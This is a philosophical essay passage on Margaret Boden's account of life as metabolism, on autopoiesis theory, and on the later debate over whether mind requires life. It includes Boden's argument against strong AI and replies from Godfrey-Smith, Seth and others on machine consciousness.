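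If metabolic reactions in a test tube are not alive, as Boden remarks, then life requires more than the right reactions. The reactions must also belong to a body that they themselves separate from its surroundings. Boden had already included this requirement in the third sense of metabolism, which "generates and maintains the distinction" between the organism's matter and everything else. Her criterion for life therefore contains much of Maturana and Varela's.

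The two accounts differ more sharply over interruptions in metabolism. Boden allowed that a frozen spore whose metabolism had stopped could still be alive if it kept the capacity to start again. Maturana and Varela allow no such pause, because they hold that autopoiesis makes the organism one thing, so its loss is "disintegration as a unity" and therefore death. If biochemists found that all activity stops in some frozen spores, their theory would imply that those spores die and that thawing brings them back to life. Boden's version handles this case better and creates no problems elsewhere in her account.

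Maturana and Varela also leave reproduction and evolution out of the definition, because a thing has to exist as a unit before it can reproduce. In their hypothesis, the first cells may have been unable to reproduce. But if a cell's ability to produce itself was spread throughout the cell, and an outside force broke it in two, each half could have continued producing itself. Any change that made cells break more easily, or divide without outside help, would have produced more cells of that kind, which would in time have displaced the rest. Evolution requires reproduction, so it came later still. Because the definition requires neither, it can count mules as alive even though they are sterile, which is a problem for definitions based on evolution.

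A neo-Darwinian may doubt that organisms subordinate everything to their own unity. A honeybee dies when it stings a mammal to defend the hive, and people sometimes kill themselves. Boden discussed altruism and suicide in the 2000 paper but did not treat them as refutations. The theory can be defended because autopoiesis is supposed to explain what makes a thing alive, not everything it does. The bee's body maintains itself until the sting destroys it. Natural selection can favour the sting because it protects the bee's relatives, and Maturana and Varela can accept that explanation, since they deny only that evolution defines life. "Total subordination" is still an exaggeration if it is meant to describe behaviour.

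### Information, function and the frog's eye

Maturana and Varela's emphasis on unity also led them to reject much of the ordinary vocabulary of biology. They hold that information passes only between two independent units, through a messenger that is "an arbitrary non-participant link". DNA is one of the parts by which a cell keeps producing itself, so in their view it is not a message, and the phrase "genetic code" is misleading. Stafford Beer at first thought this outrageous but later accepted it. Boden pointed out that DNA is arbitrary in one sense, since a different carrier of heredity might have evolved. Maturana and Varela also assume that a working part of a system cannot carry information within it. This seems wrong, because the punched cards in a Jacquard loom are working parts of the loom and carry the pattern.

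They treat several other terms in the same way. Only things that people design for a purpose have functions. An organism has no inputs or outputs, only "perturbations", and it cannot tell whether these start outside or inside it. An observer may say that an animal has learned something, but the animal only does what its present state leads it to do. Maturana and Varela say that an organism compensates internally for rhythmic changes in light and temperature, where most biologists would say that its body clock represents the time of day or the season. They attribute representations only to human beings, who can use language to reflect on their own interactions.

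Boden found this especially interesting in view of Maturana's earlier work. In 1959 he and three co-authors published "What the Frog's Eye Tells the Frog's Brain", which gave the first physiological evidence of single cells that detect particular features. These cells were in the frog's retina and included the famous "fly-detectors". The idea had come from information theory, and the paper acknowledged a debt to Oliver Selfridge's program Pandemonium, which simulated visual feature detectors of increasing complexity. The results led David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel to search for similar cells in the visual cortex, first in cats and then in monkeys. Other researchers later found cells that respond to faces or hands. In certain wading birds, one cell fires only when something touches the inner surfaces of both halves of the beak at once. Most neuroscientists would say that this cell carries the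 information that the bird has picked up something that may be edible.

Maturana came to avoid such language. He would now say that the fly perturbs the frog, and that the frog's nervous system, because of its current state, produces a well-aimed movement of the tongue. The unit that matters is the animal's conduct, not any neuron or group of neurons.

Both descriptions fit the same recordings, but the idea of a feature detector helped Hubel and Wiesel work out what to look for, and they found it. Boden had argued that evolution and metabolism belong in the concept of life because they explain so much, and feature detectors do well by the same standard. Maturana and Varela are right that an observer supplies the words "input" and "output", so we should use them carefully, but we hardly need to give them up.

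### "Living is cognition"

Maturana and Varela use the word "information" sparingly but apply "cognition" broadly. They write that "living as a process is a process of cognition", and they mean all living things, with or without a nervous system. In their view, oak trees and amoebas have knowledge, though human knowledge is more complex because it can reflect on itself. Boden observed that this makes metabolism a cognitive phenomenon as well as a biochemical one. She disagreed in the 1998 report, beginning her reply with "I demur."

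The reason, according to *Autopoiesis and Life*, is that the slogan conflates knowledge with adaptation. Evolution has adapted both buttercups and bison to their environments. One can fully describe the buttercup's adaptation without crediting the plant with knowing anything. A bison may also know things about its surroundings, but a biologist would have to establish that separately. If every adapted organism knows things by definition, the word "know" no longer distinguishes organisms that have knowledge from those that are only adapted.

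Maturana and Varela could reply that "cognition" is a technical term in their theory and means only that an organism interacts with its environment in ways that preserve its organisation. This would make the slogan true but uninteresting, and the definition would also fit many things that they do not want to call cognitive. A glider in the Game of Life survives meeting some stray live squares and is destroyed by others, so it too can survive a range of disturbances, and it fails to count as a knower only because it is not alive.

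Michel Bitbol and Pier Luigi Luisi raised a related doubt in *Autopoiesis with or without Cognition* (2004). They compared a micro-organism with a vesicle, a tiny membrane-bound sac, that takes in a chemical precursor and uses it to make more vesicles. The vesicle is autopoietic at the lowest level, but they denied that it is alive. Both take in their usual materials, which is called assimilation, but a micro-organism can also change its pattern of metabolism to deal with unfamiliar molecules, which is called accommodation. Both terms come from the psychologist Jean Piaget. Bitbol and Luisi concluded that autopoiesis is necessary but not sufficient for life, which also requires at least a minimal form of cognition.

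They agreed with Boden that autopoiesis does not amount to cognition. She had concluded that life involves self-production but need not involve cognition. They kept the link between life and cognition, and denied instead that autopoiesis is enough for life. Boden could fairly say that what they call accommodation is one more kind of adaptation. Their vesicle is still a problem for Maturana and Varela, because it is autopoietic in the physical space and hardly anyone would call it alive.

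In *Autopoiesis, Adaptivity, Teleology, Agency* (2005), Ezequiel Di Paolo tried to repair the theory from within. He pointed out that autopoiesis is all or nothing, since a system either keeps its organisation or disintegrates. The concept alone therefore cannot explain how anything could be better or worse for an organism while it is still alive. To explain this, Di Paolo added adaptivity. When an adaptive system's state drifts towards the limit of what it can survive, the system changes its own activity or its dealings with the environment before it reaches that limit. For example, a bacterium that is short of food swims towards sugar before it starts to die. On Di Paolo's view, this gives the sugar a meaning for the bacterium, and such "sense-making" is the beginning of cognition.

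Adaptivity is an improvement because it distinguishes organisms that regulate themselves from systems that merely happen not to fall apart, but it may not explain meaning. In *Strange (mental) machines* (2025), Rodriguez-Vergara, Rostowski and Husbands ask how a basic organism could evaluate its own condition. If it does so through changes in its structure, and each evaluation has to be meaningful, then something must evaluate those changes too, which leads to an infinite regress. If blind mechanisms can do the evaluating, the regress stops, but then it is unclear why anyone should speak of a mind. Boden's objection of 2000 applies to this second option, since nobody has yet shown that a bacterium that regulates itself by blind mechanisms knows anything, even though it is well adapted.

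Some theorists have drawn that conclusion themselves. Rodriguez-Vergara and colleagues describe a return, associated with Mario Villalobos, to the original theory. In this version, cognition in simple organisms involves no meaning, purpose or experience, which appear only much later, with language. This avoids the charge of attributing minds to amoebae. But what it calls cognition is very close to what Boden called adaptation, and she had already argued that calling it "cognition" only causes confusion.

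Boden preferred to think in terms of metabolism, partly because of the theory's use of "knowledge" and "cognition" and partly because Maturana and Varela's "often tortuous prose" was hard to understand. In their theory, autopoiesis is the more fundamental concept, and metabolism is the material form it takes in living things. Boden saw no need for the more fundamental concept. Metabolism in the third sense rules out strong A-Life just as firmly. With it, a biologist can explain how an oak tree stays alive and still talk about genetic information, without having to decide what the tree knows.

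## From 2000 on: whether mind requires life, and what follows for AI

Boden rejected Maturana and Varela's claim that every living thing knows something. That left open the converse claim, that only living things can know anything, which she took up at the end of *Autopoiesis and Life*. If cognition requires life, she reasoned, then strong AI requires strong A-Life, which is impossible, so strong AI is impossible too. She said she had argued neither for nor against the premise that cognition requires life, although the paper's closing lines sound less guarded.

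### From life to strong AI

Written out in full, the argument has six steps:

1. Anything alive uses and budgets energy to build and maintain its own body.
2. Creatures that exist only in a computer do not do this, so strong A-Life is impossible.
3. Anything that has a mind is alive.
4. If strong AI is true, a suitably programmed computer would have a mind, and by step 3 it would be alive.
5. Something would then be alive through programming alone, which is strong A-Life.
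6. So strong AI is false.

Boden argued for steps 1 and 2 but only supposed step 3. Step 5 also needs repair, because her term "strong A-Life" covers only virtual creatures, whereas the computer in step 4 is physical and might be inside a robot. A thinking robot would have to be alive, and the impossibility of virtual life does not rule out a living robot. The simplest repair is to leave out strong A-Life. No program makes a computer build its own body. At most, a program could direct other machinery to build it, and that machinery would be needed too. Programming alone therefore cannot make a computer alive, and if mind requires life, it cannot give a computer a mind.

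The repaired argument, if sound, excludes minds in programs and in robots like those of the 1990s, but it does not exclude all artificial minds. An artefact with a real metabolism, which Boden was prepared to call alive, might still think, since none of the six steps rules this out. Even if a program controlled the artefact's behaviour, strong AI would still be false, because the same program in an ordinary computer would produce no mind.

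Step 3 is hard to reconcile with Boden's earlier concession that the norns in *Creatures* really learn, although they are not alive. If learning is a kind of cognition, some things that are not alive have cognition. A defender of step 3 could reply that a norn learns too little to have a mind, but would then have to say how much more is needed and why only living things can have it. In the 1998 report Boden also wrote that norns neither enjoy nor suffer their history. A premise about feeling would therefore fit her earlier remarks better than one about cognition.

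### Evolution and what thoughts are about

After the 2000 paper, Boden published a chapter called "Life and Cognition" (2001) and the paper "Life and Mind" (*Minds and Machines*, 2009). In the latter she observed that people sometimes say, and more often assume, that life is necessary for mind. If they are right, A-Life matters a great deal to the philosophy of mind. But very few philosophers had tried to argue for the connection, and even those who insisted on it, mostly in the Continental tradition, had not justified it.

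She considered whether evolution could provide the justification through intentionality, the property mental states have of being about something. Ruth Millikan gave the best-known evolutionary account of intentionality. On this account, a heart has the function of pumping blood because earlier hearts, by pumping blood, enabled organisms to survive and reproduce. Millikan argues that what a mental state is about likewise depends on its function, which depends on what such states did for the creature's ancestors.

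Millikan's account explains how a frog can misrepresent its surroundings. The frog's "fly-detector" cells respond to flies, but they would also respond to a small dark pellet that an experimenter flicked past. On Millikan's account, the signal is about food because it helped earlier frogs to survive only when food was there, so the frog is wrong when the pellet triggers it. If a signal simply meant whatever caused it, the frog could never be wrong.

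Boden allowed that if an account of this kind is acceptable, biological life may "make room" for mind. But she thought it unclear whether the self-organisation involved in life must include evolution, as her example of a genetically engineered organism that cannot vary shows. Even if life does include evolution, she added, showing that life is strictly necessary for mind requires a further argument.

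That further argument looks hard to supply, because selection can occur without metabolism. The parasites in Ray's Tierra and the robot controllers that researchers have evolved both have a history of selection. If such a history is enough for intentionality, some of their states might be about something, although by Boden's criterion neither the programs nor the robots are alive. Donald Davidson's "Swampman", a molecule-for-molecule copy of a man that lightning produces by chance in a swamp, is the reverse case. He metabolises, so Boden would have to call him alive, but on Millikan's account he has no thoughts about anything because he has no evolutionary history. A defender of step 3 needs to connect mind with metabolism, since Boden's case against virtual life depends on it, but the evolutionary account connects mind with ancestry instead.

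Some philosophers doubt that evolution is enough even for intentionality. According to Rodriguez-Vergara and colleagues, Daniel Hutto and Erik Myin think evolution can explain why a simple creature's behaviour is directed at certain things, but they see no reason why a biological history should give the creature's states any meaning. On their view, a fly avoiding an obstacle needs biological norms for its behaviour but not a representation of the obstacle.

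### Human-level AI in the 2016 book

Boden returned to the question in a short book for general readers, *AI: Its Nature and Future* (2016). In a passage headed "Mind and Life", she mentions Hilary Putnam, who had appealed to the rules of language to connect consciousness with life. She also mentions the philosopher Hans Jonas and the neuroscientist Karl Friston, whose defences of the connection she regarded as unproven. She concluded that strong AI is impossible if both mind requires life and strong A-Life is impossible.

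In the next chapter she wrote that nothing in principle blocks human-level AI, "possibly excepting phenomenal consciousness", the felt quality of experience. The two passages are formally consistent because she never asserted that mind requires life. But anyone who takes that premise seriously should add cognition to the possible exceptions, since a program without a mind would lack beliefs and understanding as well as feelings.

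The passages fit together better if "human-level AI" means a machine that performs as well as people do, whether or not it has a mind. A program could then match human performance even if strong AI were false. The passages also fit if only phenomenal consciousness requires life, which would justify her exception. This second reading is more interesting, and her remark about norns points towards it, but it is narrower than her premise in 2000, which was about cognition.

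Boden separately doubted that anyone would build human-level AI in practice. This forecast looks much weaker now. *What biology can, and cannot, tell us about conscious AI* (2026) describes AI as rapidly acquiring language, vision, memory, attention, autonomy "and even forms of embodiment".

### The rules of language and animate behaviour

Paul Ziff made the appeal to language bluntly in his 1959 paper "The Feelings of Robots". He argued that "The robot feels tired" is a contradiction if taken literally, because only living creatures can feel tired and a robot is by definition not alive. He thought that robots may calculate but cannot literally reason.

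This shows at most how people spoke in 1959. In her treatment of evolution, Boden accepted that a scientific theory can properly change what a word means, which suggests a reply. Someone who wants to reserve the word "reason" for living things must show what the restriction explains.

Long (2010), in *Why Life is Necessary for Mind*, tried to do that for psychological states in general, including thoughts and purposes as well as feelings. The argument is based on what Long calls animate behaviour, the controlled and purposive behaviour of living animals. Wittgenstein remarked that nobody can make sense of a stone having sensations, but that when we look at a wriggling fly, pain "seems able to get a foothold". Long imagines a mechanical scarab beetle, powered by a watch battery, that crawls just as realistically. Once we know what it is, its movements give pain no foothold. The movements are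 the same, so the difference must lie in what we know about the fly. It needs food, avoids threats and tries to get free, and it does these things because of the kind of organism it is.

On this view, a robot has no needs or interests except those of its makers. Ziff pointed out that an engineer could make a robot act tired after lifting a feather, or cry out when someone caressed it. Long thinks that more suitable triggers would make the behaviour more convincing without making it express anything the robot feels.

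Long's main opponent, Jay Rosenberg, agreed that needs are important. He said that ELIZA, Joseph Weizenbaum's program that imitated a psychotherapist, could not understand its clients because it could not care about anything. But he thought that some future machine might have interests of its own, and he called the refusal to count such a machine as a person "protoplasmic chauvinism". William Lycan similarly imagined Harry, an android whom nobody could tell from a talented American adult, and argued that any objection to Harry's having experiences would apply equally to human beings. Long answers that Harry's insides may matter, since human emotions depend on chemicals that bind to receptors in living cells, though he grants that engineers might build equivalents.

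If Long is right, step 3 is true and covers cognition as well as consciousness. The weak point in his argument is the move from having needs to being alive. A robot's aims could be its own even if an engineer gave them to it, since an animal's basic needs also came from outside it, through natural selection. A robot that had to find ore and energy to maintain itself would seem to need them in its own right. Long could say that such a robot is alive, but it would lack most of the features on the list of biological characteristics he uses, which includes cells, DNA and RNA. If he says it is not alive, then some things have needs without being alive, and having a mind may not require life either.

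### Staying alive as a source of meaning

Jonas connected needs with metabolism in particular because an organism, unlike a stone, must keep exchanging matter with its surroundings or it will cease to exist. Its own continuation is therefore at stake in everything it does.

His work became the basis for what philosophers call the life–mind continuity thesis, the idea that mind grows out of the organisation of living things. Its best-known defender is Evan Thompson, whose *Life and mind* (2004), a tribute to Varela, connected autopoiesis with neurophenomenology, Varela's programme for combining neuroscience with careful descriptions of experience. Rodriguez-Vergara and colleagues summarise this school as reasoning that the constant threat of disintegration gives a living system a need to act, so things in the world come to matter to it, and that this is where mind begins. Di Paolo's account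 of the bacterium and the sugar belongs to this school. The thesis concerns experience as well as cognition, since its defenders want to explain how a subject could arise from processes that have no subject.

Michael Wheeler, a philosopher with some sympathy for the approach, objected that it defines the mind too narrowly. If being a cognitive system just means being a living one, then a notebook can never be part of the system that does someone's remembering, though supporters of the "extended mind" believe it can. One might answer that the person has to be alive but the notebook does not, much as Boden said of people and their pacemakers. Anyone who answers this way can no longer equate living with cognition, but can still claim that a mind must belong to something alive.

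Continuity is in any case not enough to establish step 3. Even if every mind on Earth grew out of an organism's efforts to stay alive, minds might also arise in other ways, just as flight first arose in living bodies but aeroplanes can fly too. To rule this out, one would have to show that only the risk of death can make things matter to a system, and Boden's complaint that the connection is more often stated than justified still applies. Rodriguez-Vergara and colleagues, who cite her 2009 paper, report that the thesis has recently lost support in cognitive science. Some researchers now treat the mechanisms of cognition as processes that systems other than organisms could also carry out.

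### Metabolism and experience

Godfrey-Smith, in *Mind, Matter, and Metabolism*, credits Thompson's work as an influence but separates cognition from subjective experience, meaning any state that feels like something to the system in it. He starts with bacteria. *Escherichia coli* compares the chemicals it senses now with those it sensed a few seconds earlier, then swims straight if conditions are improving or tumbles in a random direction if they are getting worse. He calls such activity "proto-cognitive" because the sensing and responding keep a metabolism going. A digital camera also senses and computes, but it has no metabolism to maintain.

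Godfrey-Smith argues that words such as "learn" and "perceive" have broad senses, which describe a system only in rough outline, and that a robot really learns and perceives in those senses. He therefore rejects step 3 for cognition of this kind and does not conclude that machines cannot think.

Experience may depend on finer detail. Inside a cell, water molecules strike each large molecule trillions of times a second, and the cell works by nudging this random motion in useful directions. Neurons change slightly whenever they are used. Small molecules such as nitric oxide pass between neurons, blood vessels and other cells, and affect how the connections between neurons change. Engineers design computers to avoid such uncontrolled changes. So a brain and a computer that match in outline still do different things, and Godfrey-Smith sees no reason to think the computer would have experiences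 like ours. This is a functionalist argument, since it depends on what the parts do and gives no special status to carbon or protein.

Godfrey-Smith uses it against a thought experiment by David Chalmers, in which a person has a silicon backup that duplicates the brain's functional organisation. A switch passes control of the body rapidly between the brain and the backup. The person's behaviour never changes, so Chalmers finds it implausible that their experience could jump about or flicker in and out. He concludes that experience depends only on functional organisation. Godfrey-Smith replies that no such backup is possible with ordinary computer hardware. Each switch would bring some change in timing or variability, and replacing neurons one at a time would bring more and more such changes.

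Chalmers could answer that human brains also vary in timing from day to day, and people remain conscious throughout. Defenders of a biological view must show that fine differences matter to experience, not just that they exist. Godfrey-Smith argues that some of them matter to cognition, especially those that let a brain change through its own activity. But he claims only that nothing compels us to credit computers with human-like experience, and his argument supports that claim. He also leaves room for an artificial system that carries out living activity, though he thinks building one would require a different path from familiar AI and robotics.

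### Seth's biological naturalism

The neuroscientist Anil Seth, who works at Boden's old university, goes further in *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism*, arguing that consciousness depends on our nature as living organisms. He considers real artificial consciousness unlikely on AI's present course but more plausible if AI becomes more like a brain or a living thing. Like Boden, he does not rule out artificial organisms. Because he distinguishes consciousness from intelligence, the growing abilities of AI systems do not count directly against his thesis.

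*From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026) sets out the logic of his position. Computational functionalism holds that the right computation is sufficient for consciousness, while biological naturalism holds that some properties of life may be necessary. If functionalism is false, that is very likely enough to rule out consciousness in digital computers, whether or not life is necessary. Likewise, anyone who showed that no program is sufficient for a mind would refute strong AI without step 3, as Searle thought he had done. Boden's conditional is useful to those who find the connection between mind and life more convincing than any direct argument against functionalism.

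Among the properties that may be necessary, Seth emphasises autopoiesis, an organism's stake in its own survival, and the brain's predictions about the state of its own body. His emphasis on prediction brings him close to Friston, who describes both organisms and brains as maintaining their order by reducing the mismatch between what they expect and what they sense. *Behavioral and Brain Sciences* published the article with commentaries. In *Biological Naturalism Without the Primacy of Prediction*, Godfrey-Smith (2025) welcomed the biological approach but thought the reliance on prediction "probably a wrong turn".

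Other replies question whether life is what matters. Kleiner, in *Defining Biological Naturalism*, points out that most of the properties Seth explores might not be unique to living systems. This is the most damaging reply for anyone who wants to use Seth's work to support step 3. For instance, if consciousness depends on predicting one's own internal state, a machine that did so might be conscious without being alive. *Diverse Intelligence* uses hybrids of evolved and engineered materials, and unexpected abilities in very simple systems, to argue that nobody is likely to find convincing limits on what a conscious thing can be made of. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) cites Leonard Dung's commentary, "Why I Am Not a Biological Naturalist", as a counterargument.

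A defender of step 3 could appeal to a property that only living things have, such as metabolism. Schwitzgebel, in *Do Computers Have the Wrong "Substrate" for Consciousness?*, describes a problem with one such appeal. Suppose two systems both learn flexibly, use sophisticated language, cooperate and give up short-term gains for long-term goals. If only one is conscious, purely because of what they are made of, then consciousness makes no difference to any of these abilities, though most people would expect it to play some part in them. Godfrey-Smith can avoid this problem if the fine workings of a metabolism affect how a mind operates, but he then has to find that difference in what the two systems can do or in how they do it.
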